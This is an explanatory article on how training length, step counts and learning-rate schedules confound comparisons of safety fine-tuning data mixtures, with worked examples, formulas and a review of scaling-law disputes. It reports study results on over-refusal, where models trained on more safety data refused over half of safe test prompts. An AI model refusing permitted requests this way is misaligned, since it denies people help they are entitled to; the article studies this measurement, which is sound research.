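# Training steps and learning-rate schedules as confounds in data-mixture comparisons for safety fine-tuning

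## What a safety data-mixture comparison is, and what changes along with the data

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that shapes which requests a language model refuses and which it answers. To find out which data works best, researchers often run a mixture ablation, in which they train copies of the same starting model on different combinations of data and compare how the finished models behave. Each training run is called an arm. One arm might contain only refusals, another might add ordinary questions with helpful answers, and a third might add harmless questions that look dangerous. If the third model behaves best, researchers would naturally conclude that the harmless questions that look dangerous helped.

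That conclusion follows only if the arms differ in nothing but their data, and they often differ in other ways too. If every arm makes the same number of passes over its own data, an arm with more data trains for longer, with more updates to the model's weights and a learning-rate schedule stretched over the longer run. The third model in the example therefore got more training as well as the look-alike questions.

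### How supervised fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that can already predict text and trains it further on examples. Each example pairs a request with a target response, the answer the model should learn to give. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the target response, and the loss is a number that is high when those probabilities are low. The training software computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out how to change each weight to lower it, and moves the weights a little in that direction. Each update is called a step, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

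Written out, a step looks like this:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) × u(t)

Here w(t) stands for the weights before step t, u(t) for the direction that the optimizer (the update rule) derives from the batch, and η(t) for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The learning rate usually changes over a run, following a learning-rate schedule that typically raises it during a short warm-up and then lowers it, often to zero. In the software, a separate component called the scheduler sets the learning rate. *Optimizers and schedulers*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, shows the scheduler recalculating it after every update.

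The number of steps follows from three settings:

steps = epochs × examples / batch size

The batch size here is the number of examples that contribute to one update. It can be much larger than the number of examples on the graphics card at any moment, because software often saves memory by processing a batch in smaller pieces and updating the weights only after the last piece. The last batch of an epoch is rarely full, so calculating the number of steps involves some rounding. For example, a user's training log in the forum thread *Trainer optimizer* shows 13,121 examples, a batch size of 16 and four epochs. Dividing 13,121 by 16 gives just over 820, which rounds up to 821 steps per epoch and gives 3,284 in total, the same as in the log.

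A decaying schedule needs the total number of steps in advance so that the learning rate reaches zero at the last one. Hugging Face's tutorial *A full training loop* multiplies the number of epochs by the number of batches and passes the result to the scheduler, which lowers the rate linearly to zero. The library's ready-made training class does this automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation, it defaults to three epochs and a linear schedule. Adding a thousand examples without changing any settings therefore changes the learning rate at almost every step.

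In a fixed-epoch design, every arm makes the same number of passes over its own data. It is easy to end up with this design. For example, a public training script, *SFT-300 / script.sh*, makes the number of safety samples a variable but always uses six epochs, a cosine decay and a warm-up over the first 3% of the run. Changing the variable creates a new arm, and the software calculates a new run length and schedule for it. In a fixed-step design, every arm gets the same number of steps, batch size and schedule, regardless of how much data it has. This takes no special code, because the Trainer class has a maximum-steps setting that overrides the number of epochs and cycles through the data until the run reaches that number of steps.

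### The data and the two outcomes

Refusal data pair harmful requests with refusals. For example, a request might ask for a text message that tricks someone's grandmother into revealing her bank password, and the target response would decline and perhaps offer advice on spotting such scams. In Google's safety tuning guide for developers, the typical data for this stage are pairs of adversarial queries and safe responses.

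Harmless data pair ordinary requests with helpful answers, such as a request for dinner ideas using leftover rice and a reply with some recipes. These examples keep the model useful and train it to answer most requests. Fine-tuning only on refusals gives the model no examples of when it should answer instead.

Contrastive data are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful target responses. For example, the request might be "How do I blow up a photo to poster size?", and the target response explains how to enlarge the photo. Often the data also include a harmful request with nearly the same wording, such as "How do I blow up a postbox?", whose target response is a refusal. To get both right, a model has to use the rest of the sentence as well as the phrase "blow up".

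Researchers judge the resulting models on two outcomes, and lower is better for both. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that draw a harmful answer. Over-refusal is refusing safe requests, and researchers usually report it as a share of safe test prompts. Either is easy to reduce to zero alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, and a model that answers everything has no over-refusal. The interesting mixtures improve one outcome without making the other much worse, and the usual argument for contrastive data is that it does this.

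### When training length is a confound

A confound is a factor that changes together with the one under study and could produce the observed difference by itself. If a research group trained all its refusal-heavy arms on Tuesdays, the weekday would change along with the data, but it would not be a confound because weekdays have no effect on refusals. The number of training steps and the learning rate can be confounds because together they govern how far the weights move from where they started. A model that has taken twice as many steps on refusals may refuse more for that reason alone, whatever else was in the mixture.

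Whether training length counts as a confound also depends on the claim. If a developer always trains for three epochs and wants to know the effect of adding a dataset, a fixed-epoch comparison answers the question, because the extra steps are part of what the developer will do. A researcher who concludes that contrastive examples reduce over-refusal because of their content is making a stronger claim. The extra steps are then a rival explanation, and the experiment has to rule it out or at least show that their effect is small.

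### A worked example from 2023

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) studied how much safety data an instruction-following model needs. The models are long out of date, but the design is simple enough to check by hand.

Bianchi and colleagues took their harmless data from a cleaned version of Alpaca, randomly sampling 20,000 instructions. Levanter's *Fine Tuning* tutorial describes the original Alpaca as 52,000 input and output pairs, which its creators made by asking an OpenAI model to extend a smaller seed set. For the safety data, Bianchi and colleagues drew 2,000 questions from a red-teaming dataset, a collection of human attempts to provoke harmful replies. They had GPT-3.5-turbo turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. For the different arms, they added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples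 to the same 20,000 instructions. They trained every arm for four epochs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

Two more quantities help in reading this design. The proportion of safety data is its share of the training examples (one could also count tokens, which would give different figures, since refusals tend to be short). Safety exposures are the number of times the run processes a safety example, counting repeats, so 100 examples over four epochs make 400 exposures. The steps formula and the settings above give:

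| Safety examples added | Proportion of examples | Total steps | Safety exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 625 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 628 | 400 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 634 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 641 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 656 | 4,000 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 672 | 6,000 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 688 | 8,000 |

These step counts are all slightly too high because Bianchi and colleagues took 500 validation examples out of each training set. The corrected range is about 609 to 672 steps. Either way, the longest run is only a tenth longer than the shortest, and the model processes about 80,000 Alpaca examples in every arm, counting repeats. Total length is a minor problem here because the base of harmless data is large. If the base had been 2,000 instructions instead of 20,000, adding 2,000 safety examples would have doubled the run from 63 steps to 125.

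The schedule is less certain. The appendix gives the learning rate but not the warm-up or the form of decay. It lists Alpaca-LoRA, a public codebase, as the source of the training code. That codebase uses Hugging Face's Trainer, so my best guess is a linear decay that lasted about a tenth longer in the largest arm than in the smallest. I don't expect that difference to matter much.

Checkpoint selection is a bigger unknown. Bianchi and colleagues evaluated each run every 50 steps and kept the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) with the lowest validation loss. The models they compared may therefore come from well before the end of training, and from different steps, which the paper does not report. The selection criterion also differed slightly between arms, because they drew the validation examples at random from each arm's own training set. About 45 of the 500 validation examples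 would be safety examples in the largest arm, and none would be in the arm without safety data.

With no added safety data, the researchers judged 44 of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions unsafe, an attack success rate of 88%. For the full comparison, they used a model that scores the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 4, with OpenAI's content moderation tool as a second measure. Harmfulness fell on both measures with as few as 100 safety examples, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. General ability barely changed. For example, accuracy on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, was 77.16 without safety data and 77.09 with 2,000 safety examples. These figures are for LLaMA 7B, and LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

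Over-refusal, by contrast, rose with more safety data. The test was 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, a suite of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as where one can shoot a photo. The model with 2,000 safety examples gave an exaggerated safety response to more than half of them. Each answer changes the rate by two percentage points, so the rate is imprecise, but the rise is clear enough.

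Something about the safety data caused the drop in harmfulness. Extra training steps are a poor explanation, because the drop begins at 100 safety examples, where the run is only three steps longer than the run with no safety data.

The cause of the over-refusal is harder to identify, because the proportion of safety examples and the number of exposures to them rise together across the table. The largest arm may over-refuse because one example in eleven was a safety example, or because the model had processed such examples 8,000 times. If the proportion matters, a developer could add more harmless data to dilute the refusals. If exposures matter, dilution would do little, and the developer would need to train on the refusals fewer times. The variety of safety examples could also be the cause, since the number of distinct examples rises too. When the number of epochs and the base data are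 fixed, that number determines both the proportion and the exposures, so no choice of arms can separate the three explanations. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few contrastive examples like the XSTest prompts. That is plausible but untested, because none of these arms included contrastive data as a separate ingredient.

In the same paper, Bianchi and colleagues also made a comparison without this difficulty. They trained further models on safety data written as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), or as an even mix of the two. For a given amount of safety data, these arms have the same number of examples, and so the same proportion of safety data, exposures and total steps. The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions.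 Apart from checkpoint selection, only the form of the requests can explain the difference.

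## Why proportion, exposures and total steps cannot all be separated

In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, the proportion of safety examples and the number of exposures to them rose together. Simple arithmetic ties these two quantities to each other and to the length of the run. A run of S steps with a batch size of B processes S × B examples, counting repeats. If refusals make up a proportion p of those examples, then

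refusal exposures = p × S × B

The same equation holds for harmless and contrastive data, each with its own proportion. Batch size usually stays the same across arms, so any two of proportion, exposures and total steps determine the third. A researcher therefore can't change the proportion while holding exposures and steps constant, even with unlimited computing power. For example, 3,200 refusal exposures at a proportion of 25% and a batch size of 32 require 3,200 / (0.25 × 32) = 400 steps. Getting the same exposures in 200 steps requires a proportion of 50%.

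Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, use a version of this identity for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. They mixed a scarce source, such as 50 million tokens of German, into plentiful English. The number of times a run repeats the German text is

repetitions = German share of tokens × total training tokens / distinct German tokens

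Multiplying the first two terms gives the exposures, counted in tokens. For the 50-million-token set, the best German share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million weights and only 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model also trained on about five times as much text, because each run used roughly 100 tokens per weight. Putting those figures into the identity gives about 19 repetitions for the small model and 20 for the large one, so the exposures were nearly the same even though the proportions were very different.

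Changing the batch size would let a researcher vary the proportion while holding exposures and steps fixed, but it would introduce another difference between the arms. For example, a researcher could put 32 refusals in every batch, add 0, 32 or 96 harmless examples to make batches of 32, 64 and 128, and run 100 steps in each arm. Larger batches give less noisy updates and often need a different learning rate, so the arms would still differ in how they trained.

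### Adding data, substituting data and training longer

Because changing the proportion always changes something else, a mixture ablation needs a more specific question than "what does the proportion do?" There are three natural candidates, which one example can illustrate. A developer has 1,600 refusal examples, uses a batch size of 32, and considers training with 0, 1,600 or 4,800 harmless examples alongside them.

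*Adding data* means keeping all the refusals, including harmless examples as well, and making the usual number of passes over the data. Refusal exposures stay the same and the run gets longer. *Substituting data* means replacing some refusals with harmless examples while keeping the run the same length, so refusal exposures fall. *Training longer* means running more steps on the same mixture, so exposures to every component rise by the same factor.

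The table shows the example under two designs. The fixed-epoch design runs for two epochs and adds data, while the fixed-step design runs for 200 steps and substitutes it for other data.

| Design | Harmless examples | Refusal proportion | Steps | Refusal exposures | Passes over refusals | Harmless exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two epochs | 0 | 100% | 100 | 3,200 | 2 | 0 |
| Two epochs | 1,600 | 50% | 200 | 3,200 | 2 | 3,200 |
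| Two epochs | 4,800 | 25% | 400 | 3,200 | 2 | 9,600 |
| 200 steps | 0 | 100% | 200 | 6,400 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 steps | 1,600 | 50% | 200 | 3,200 | 2 | 3,200 |
| 200 steps | 4,800 | 25% | 200 | 1,600 | 1 | 4,800 |

The arm with 1,600 harmless examples is the same run in both designs, so any difference between their results comes from the other arms. To test the effect of training longer, the developer could train on that arm's 50% mixture for 100, 200 and 400 steps, which gives 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 refusal exposures.

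*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs on the same data, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Validation loss was lowest after about two epochs, but an automated judge rated the answers after eight epochs as at least as good. More passes can evidently improve behaviour after validation loss has stopped improving.

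The three questions are also related, because adding data combines the other two changes. Training the refusal-only arm for 200 steps instead of 100 doubles its refusal exposures to 6,400. Replacing half of the examples processed in that longer run with harmless ones brings the refusal exposures back to 3,200 and produces the 50% arm of the two-epoch design. The difference between the first two fixed-epoch arms is therefore the effect of training longer plus the effect of substitution, and these could easily have opposite signs. If the longer run on refusals lowered the attack success rate by 20 points and the substitution raised it by 20, the fixed-epoch experiment would show no effect from adding harmless data.

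*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the amount of each kind of data or the ratio between them matters more. In one set-up, the researchers kept a full set of general conversations and added anywhere from 1/256 of their maths and code data to all of it, always training for three epochs with a batch size of 16. General ability barely changed, and they concluded that the ratio is insignificant. But as they added maths and code data, the proportion of general data fell and the number of steps grew, while exposures to the general data stayed the same. The simplest explanation is probably that general ability depends on exposures, but the same result would appear if longer training helped and dilution hurt by similar amounts. Coding scores fit the pattern less well. With the same amount of code data,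 they varied depending on how much general data accompanied it. Dong and colleagues suspect that this is because the general conversations also contained some code.

### Repeats and distinct examples

The fixed-step design in the table trains every arm for the same number of steps, but it changes how often the refusals repeat. Each refusal appears four times in the refusal-only arm and once in the arm with the most harmless data. Repetition varies more in the experiments in *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025). They keep training at 1,024 batches by setting the number of epochs to 16,384 divided by the number of training examples, so a set of 1,024 examples gets 16 passes and a set of 8,192 gets two.

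The developer could avoid this by changing the number of distinct refusals instead. With 800 refusals and 2,400 harmless examples, two epochs take 200 steps and each refusal appears twice, as in the 50% arm, but there are half as many distinct refusals. This is still substitution, but of distinct examples. When all the arms have datasets of the same size, fixed epochs and fixed steps are the same design. *CHIPS* (2025), which compares methods of choosing training data for an image and text model, calculates the number of steps from the number of examples each method keeps and gives every method the same number.

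Repetition sometimes matters a lot, even when the number of updates is fixed. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions. With 51,200 updates and a batch size of one, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three sets of hard maths and science questions after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples. Both runs used the same kind of data and the same total number of exposures.

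Much of that gain seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers. About 24% of the single-pass model's attempts finished, against 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished attempt can't give a correct answer. Refusals are short, so they may not benefit from repetition in the same way. Too much repetition can also hurt. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128, again with the same number of updates. A researcher therefore can't assume that four passes over the refusals and one pass differ only in exposures.

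The surrounding data affect this too. In Sedova and colleagues' pretraining runs, the scarce text could repeat 15 to 20 times before further repetition stopped paying off, whereas earlier work on repeating an entire dataset had suggested a limit of about four. They attribute the difference to the steady supply of fresh general text. To describe the diminishing value of repeats, they use the formula

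effective data = distinct data × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k)))

where r is the number of repetitions and k is a constant fitted to the results. When r is small compared with k, each pass counts almost fully, and when r is large, another pass adds almost nothing. If refusals behave similarly, 6,400 exposures from four passes over 1,600 examples are worth somewhat less than 6,400 exposures to distinct examples.

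### Weighting exposures by the learning rate

An exposure also counts the same whether it occurs at the peak of the learning-rate schedule or near the end, when the updates are tiny. A better measure of how much a component changes the weights would account for the learning rate at each exposure.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, provide the basis for one. They wanted to know how much each training example changes the loss on a given test example. The gradient of an example is the list of numbers that says how its loss responds to a small change in each weight. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step moves the weights against the average gradient of the batch, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. One training example therefore lowers the test loss at that step by roughly

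η(t) × (training gradient · test gradient) / B

where η(t) is the learning rate and the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Summing over every step that uses the example gives its influence over the whole run. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use a similar sum to choose instruction data, with one term per epoch weighted by that epoch's average learning rate.

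To get from single examples to a whole component, add up the influence of all its examples and suppose that the product of gradients has the same average value throughout the run. That is a crude assumption, since the first refusals probably teach a model more than the last ones. What remains is a quantity that depends only on the training set-up:

learning-rate-weighted exposure = sum over steps of η(t) × the component's share of batch t

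Suppose the learning rate in the worked example falls linearly from 0.0001 to zero, so that it averages 0.00005. Multiplying the number of steps by this average and by the refusals' share of the data gives the total learning rate applied to the refusals. In the two-epoch design, this total is 100 × 0.00005 × 1 = 0.005 without harmless data, 200 × 0.00005 × 0.5 = 0.005 with 1,600 harmless examples, and 400 × 0.00005 × 0.25 = 0.005 with 4,800. In the 200-step design, the totals are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025.

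If the schedule keeps the same shape when it stretches, its average learning rate doesn't depend on the number of steps. If the refusals are also spread evenly through the run, the sum equals the average learning rate × p × S, which is the same as the average learning rate × refusal exposures / B. When the number of epochs is fixed, no term in the second expression changes however much harmless data the developer adds, so the two-epoch values match.

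This argument depends on the mixture staying steady throughout training. If the 200-step arm with equal numbers of refusals and harmless examples had all its refusals in the first half, their learning-rate-weighted exposure would be 0.0075. If the same refusals were all in the second half, it would be 0.0025, a third as much. Random shuffling keeps the mixture close to even. The schedule must also keep the same shape across run lengths, which a warm-up lasting a fixed number of steps may prevent.

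The refusals' share may stay constant under fixed epochs, but the sum of learning rates over all the data rises from 0.005 to 0.01 to 0.02 as the runs get longer. Researchers who model training often use this sum as a measure of training time. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) calls it intrinsic time, and *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) compares runs with different schedules at points where their sums are equal. *Puro-2B* (2026) applies the same multi-power law to individual groups of weights. The law needs a separate term for the extra improvement that comes from lowering the learning rate, so two runs with equal sums can finish with different losses. Measured by the sum, the largest two-epoch arm trains for four times as long as the smallest, and harmless data accounts for all the additional time.

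### Why Adam makes the calculation approximate

People usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close variant, and almost never with plain SGD. Garima and colleagues note that their formula has to change for such optimizers. Under SGD, the refusals' contribution to an update is their share of the batch times their average gradient. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, lists as an advantage that rescaling the gradients doesn't change the size of the updates. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), an SGD update scales with the learning rate times the gradient, while an Adam update scales with the learning rate alone.

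A simplified case shows why this matters for mixtures. Suppose refusals always push a weight in the same direction and harmless examples don't affect it. When half of each batch is harmless, the average gradient on this weight is half as large as in a batch of only refusals. SGD then moves the weight half as far per step, and doubling the number of steps makes up for it exactly. Adam scales the smaller gradient back up, so each step moves the weight about as far as before, and doubling the number of steps moves it about twice as far. With Adam, the weight would move in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 across the two-epoch arms and equally far in all the 200-step arms.

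For other weights, the harmless examples may produce large gradients of varying sign. Adam then divides by a larger number, and the refusals' contribution to the update can shrink by more than their share of the batch did. A real model has weights of both sorts and many in between, so the refusals' total effect could shrink by more or less than their share.

In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an example's contribution depends on the optimizer. They retrained a model on random subsets of its data and calculated each example's Shapley value, its average contribution to performance across the subsets. The values under SGD and Adam had a correlation of only about 0.06. Values for single examples are small and noisy, so totals for thousands of refusals may well agree better. Even so, learning-rate-weighted exposure is best treated as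 a rough guide to how much refusal training each arm received, and arms with the same value may still be affected differently.

### Share of examples and share of tokens

All the proportions so far count examples, but training computes the loss on tokens, and refusals tend to be short. Suppose 10% of the examples are refusals of 30 tokens each and the rest are answers of 300 tokens. In every ten examples, the one refusal supplies 30 target tokens and the nine answers supply 2,700. If the software averages the loss over all the target tokens in a batch, as a standard cross-entropy loss does by default, refusals have a weight of 30 / 2,730, or about 1.1%. If it averages within each example first and then across examples, their weight is 10%. Two research groups could therefore report the same mixture but give refusals weights that differ about ninefold.

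This also changes the result for fixed epochs. With these lengths, refusals supply all the target tokens in the refusal-only arm, 9.1% in the arm with 1,600 harmless examples and 3.2% in the arm with 4,800. If we use these token shares instead of example shares, the learning-rate-weighted exposures in the two-epoch design are 0.005, 0.0009 and 0.0006. Adding longer answers would then reduce the weight of the refusals by more than 80%, even though the run still processes each refusal twice. As before, this calculation is exact only for SGD, and Adam could offset part of the reduction.

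Averaging the loss within each example doesn't give all examples an equal effect on training either. Xia and colleagues used this kind of loss and found that shorter answers tend to produce larger gradients. Their original influence formula therefore favoured short examples so heavily that it chose worse training data, and they corrected for this by comparing only the directions of the gradients. Short refusals may likewise affect the weights more than their 10% share suggests.

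### Mixture experiments and mixture-amount experiments

Statisticians have dealt with a similar problem in recipes for decades. A mixture experiment varies the proportions of the ingredients in something like cement or a medicine and measures how well the product performs. The proportions have to add up to one, so raising one always lowers at least one other. Henry Scheffé proposed the standard models for such data in 1958, and Draper and Pukelsheim, in *Mixture models based on homogeneous polynomials*, restate them. For refusal and harmless data with proportions x_r and x_h, the simplest one is

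y = b_r × x_r + b_h × x_h

Here y is the expected result, such as the attack success rate, and each b is the predicted result of training on that component alone. Adding a term in x_r × x_h allows a mixture to do better or worse than the weighted average of its components' results. Researchers who believe that refusal and contrastive data work especially well together are proposing such a term.

These models contain no term for the amount of mixture. Piepel and Cornell (1987) define a mixture experiment as one in which the result depends only on the proportions, and note that experimenters often ensure this by holding the total constant. If the total varies and may affect the result, they call it a mixture-amount experiment. In fine-tuning, the natural measure of the total is the number of examples processed, A = S × B. A fixed-step ablation is then an ordinary mixture experiment, while a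 fixed-epoch ablation with datasets of different sizes is a mixture-amount experiment, even if the researchers analyse only the proportions.

Hasan and Ahmed (2024), in *Order of Addition in Mixture-Amount Experiments*, give the simplest model that includes both, which Piepel and Cornell developed in 1985. For two components it is

y = b_r × x_r + b_h × x_h + c_r × x_r × A + c_h × x_h × A

The b coefficients describe the effect of the proportions, and the c coefficients describe how the result changes with the amount. Since x_r × A is the number of refusal exposures, the identity is built into the model. If b_r and b_h are equal, the first two terms collapse into a constant and the result depends only on the exposures:

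y = a + c_r × refusal exposures + c_h × harmless exposures

Hasan and Ahmed call this the component-amount model. For fine-tuning, the constant a is the starting model's score before any exposures. Neither the component-amount model nor the previous one can be right over a wide range, because an attack success rate must stay between 0% and 100%, but they make the problem easy to see.

Either design can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. If harmless data had no effect and the attack success rate were 80% minus one percentage point for every 100 refusal exposures, the two-epoch arms would all score 48%. The 200-step arms would score 16%, 48% and 64%, and a researcher might conclude that harmless data make models unsafe. If instead the content of the data were irrelevant and the rate fell from 80% by eight points for every 100 training steps, the 200-step arms would all score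 64%. The two-epoch arms would score 72%, 64% and 48%, as if harmless data made models safer.

Estimating all four coefficients requires arms that vary the proportion and the amount independently. Adding more arms to the two-epoch or fixed-step design doesn't achieve this. In the two-epoch design, x_r × A is 3,200 in every arm, so the c_r term is constant. Raising c_r and lowering both b coefficients to match would leave every prediction the same, so no amount of data from this design could show which values are right. In the fixed-step design, A is constant, so the b and c terms rise and fall together.

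Experimenters in other fields have long varied the total amount as well as the blend. Hasan and Ahmed describe a 1955 study in which researchers tested ten blends of three hormones, each at three total doses, on 30 groups of 12 mice, so they could separate the effect of the blend from the effect of the dose. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, lists the total amount among the factors to consider when planning a mixture experiment. Piepel (2007), in *Mixture Experiments*, includes mixture-amount and component-amount models among eight possible approaches.

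The best proportions may also depend on the amount of training. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) compares two formulas for predicting a model's loss from its data mixture, its size and the number of training tokens. The simpler formula adds the effects of these factors, so the best mixture is the same for short and long runs. The other lets the factors interact, so the best mixture can change as training continues, and it often predicted the results much more accurately. If safety fine-tuning works similarly, the mixture that performs best at 200 steps may not be the best at 400.

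### The case for fixed epochs

Fixed epochs are still a defensible choice. They give every example in every arm the same number of passes, so a difference between arms can't arise because one model memorised its refusals while another was barely trained on them. They also keep the number of refusal exposures constant. At least under SGD, they keep learning-rate-weighted exposure constant too, provided that mixing is steady, each example has equal weight and the schedule shape is unchanged.

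Fixing the number of steps can leave much of a large dataset unused. If the developer in the worked example had 14,400 harmless examples, a 200-step run would stop after 6,400 of the 16,000 examples in the combined set. It would use only about 640 of the 1,600 refusals. Nobody with that many carefully written refusals would train that way, and a comparison that did so would provide little evidence about the value of the full dataset.

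Fixing the number of epochs is also closer to how people work. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* points out that the amount of data usually depends on what exists, so developers choose the number of passes. A developer who obtains another 4,800 harmless examples will probably add them to the training set and run the same script, which will then train for 300 more steps.

A fixed-epoch comparison therefore measures the effect of adding data. It can't show what would happen if harmless examples replaced refusals in a run of the same length, or how the original mixture would have performed with more training.

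## How the length of a run changes its learning-rate schedule

How much a longer run changes the learning rate at each step follows from the schedule's formula. Take a run of S steps whose warm-up lasts W steps. During warm-up, the learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to its peak:

η(t) = peak × t / W

After that, linear decay to zero follows

η(t) = peak × (S − t) / (S − W)

and cosine decay, which is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end, follows

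η(t) = peak × ½ × (1 + cos(π × (t − W) / (S − W)))

Training scripts often set the warm-up length W as a fraction of the total steps S, so a longer run has a longer warm-up and a longer decay. With a 10% warm-up, runs of 100, 200 and 400 steps warm up for 10, 20 and 40 steps. With linear decay, the learning rate at step 20 has fallen to 89% of its peak in the 100-step run, just reached its peak in the 200-step run, and risen to half its peak in the 400-step run.

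The decay creates larger differences. The table below ignores warm-up and gives the position of each run at step 100. The last column is the sum of the learning rates over the first 100 steps, with the peak rate counted as 1.

| Length of run | Rate at step 100, linear | Rate at step 100, cosine | Summed rate so far, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0% of peak | 0% of peak | 50 |
| 200 steps | 50% | 50% | 75 |
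| 400 steps | 75% | 85% | 87.5 |

Comparing the three runs at step 100 therefore matches the number of updates but not the position in the schedule. The shortest run has finished by then, while the longest is only a quarter of the way through its schedule, and its learning rate summed over the steps so far is 75% higher. After the first of two epochs, all three runs are halfway through their schedules, with learning rates at half their peak, but they have taken 50, 100 and 200 steps. Checkpoints can match in both respects only if the runs have the same length.

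### Why an unfinished run differs from a finished one

Each batch is a small sample of the data, so every update contains some noise. While the learning rate is high, this noise keeps the weights moving around a good solution without settling into it. As the rate falls, these movements shrink and the loss drops, often quickly. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) measured the loss at points on the straight line between a model's weights before and after the decay. The loss fell smoothly along the line, which suggests that the decay moves the model to the bottom of a valley it has already reached.

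*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) puts the two effects into one formula for the loss at a given step:

loss = L0 + A × S1^(−α) − C × S2

S1 is the sum of the learning rates so far, S2 measures how much the rate has come down, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. At step 100, the 400-step run in the table has a larger S1 than the finished 100-step run but a much smaller S2, so the constants determine which model has the lower loss.

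In pretraining, a finished run usually produces a better model than a longer run stopped at the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained to completion on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points of a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tasks and maths problems.

Mid-run checkpoints can still be useful for comparing arms that share a schedule. *ZEMA* (2026), which compares a new optimizer with the standard AdamW, includes results from early in runs of 3.2 billion tokens. It cautions that the two optimizers can be compared with each other at each checkpoint, but neither can be compared with a finished run. The same applies to a fixed-step mixture ablation, where every arm has the same learning rate at every step.

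In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned several public checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones had also reached a lower learning rate, and either difference could have caused the drop. To remove this confound, the researchers pretrained small models from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When the fine-tuning learning rate was high enough, the models with the most pretraining still did worse. So the length of training seems to matter by itself here, though the controlled models had at most 90 million weights.

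### The scaling-law dispute

The best-known argument about mismatched schedules concerns how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, with a 3,000-step warm-up and a cosine decay to zero. They used the loss partway through these runs to estimate what a smaller budget would achieve. They found that the choice of schedule made little difference at convergence, but the mid-run losses came from models far from convergence. They concluded that a tenfold increase in computing should go mostly into size, with a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text.

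Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) objected in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Kaplan and colleagues had underestimated what training on less text could do, because a model stopped long before the end of its schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule fits the run. They tested cosine schedules 1 to 5 times as long as the run and found clearly worse results once the schedule was more than 25% too long. With schedules matched to the length of each run, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-weight Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

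*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the schedules caused the disagreement. The team reproduced the earlier result and then corrected one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs. They measured the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power a. Kaplan and colleagues had an exponent of 0.88 before adjusting for batch size and 0.73 afterwards, and Hoffmann and colleagues had 0.5. The results below are for RefinedWeb, a web dataset. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last goes back to a constant learning rate.

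| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Matching cosine decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

Decay was evidently not the main cause of the dispute. Matching the decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian and colleagues reached almost exactly 0.5 with no decay. A second dataset gave similar results. The size of each correction might change if they were applied in a different order, but the last row doesn't depend on the order.

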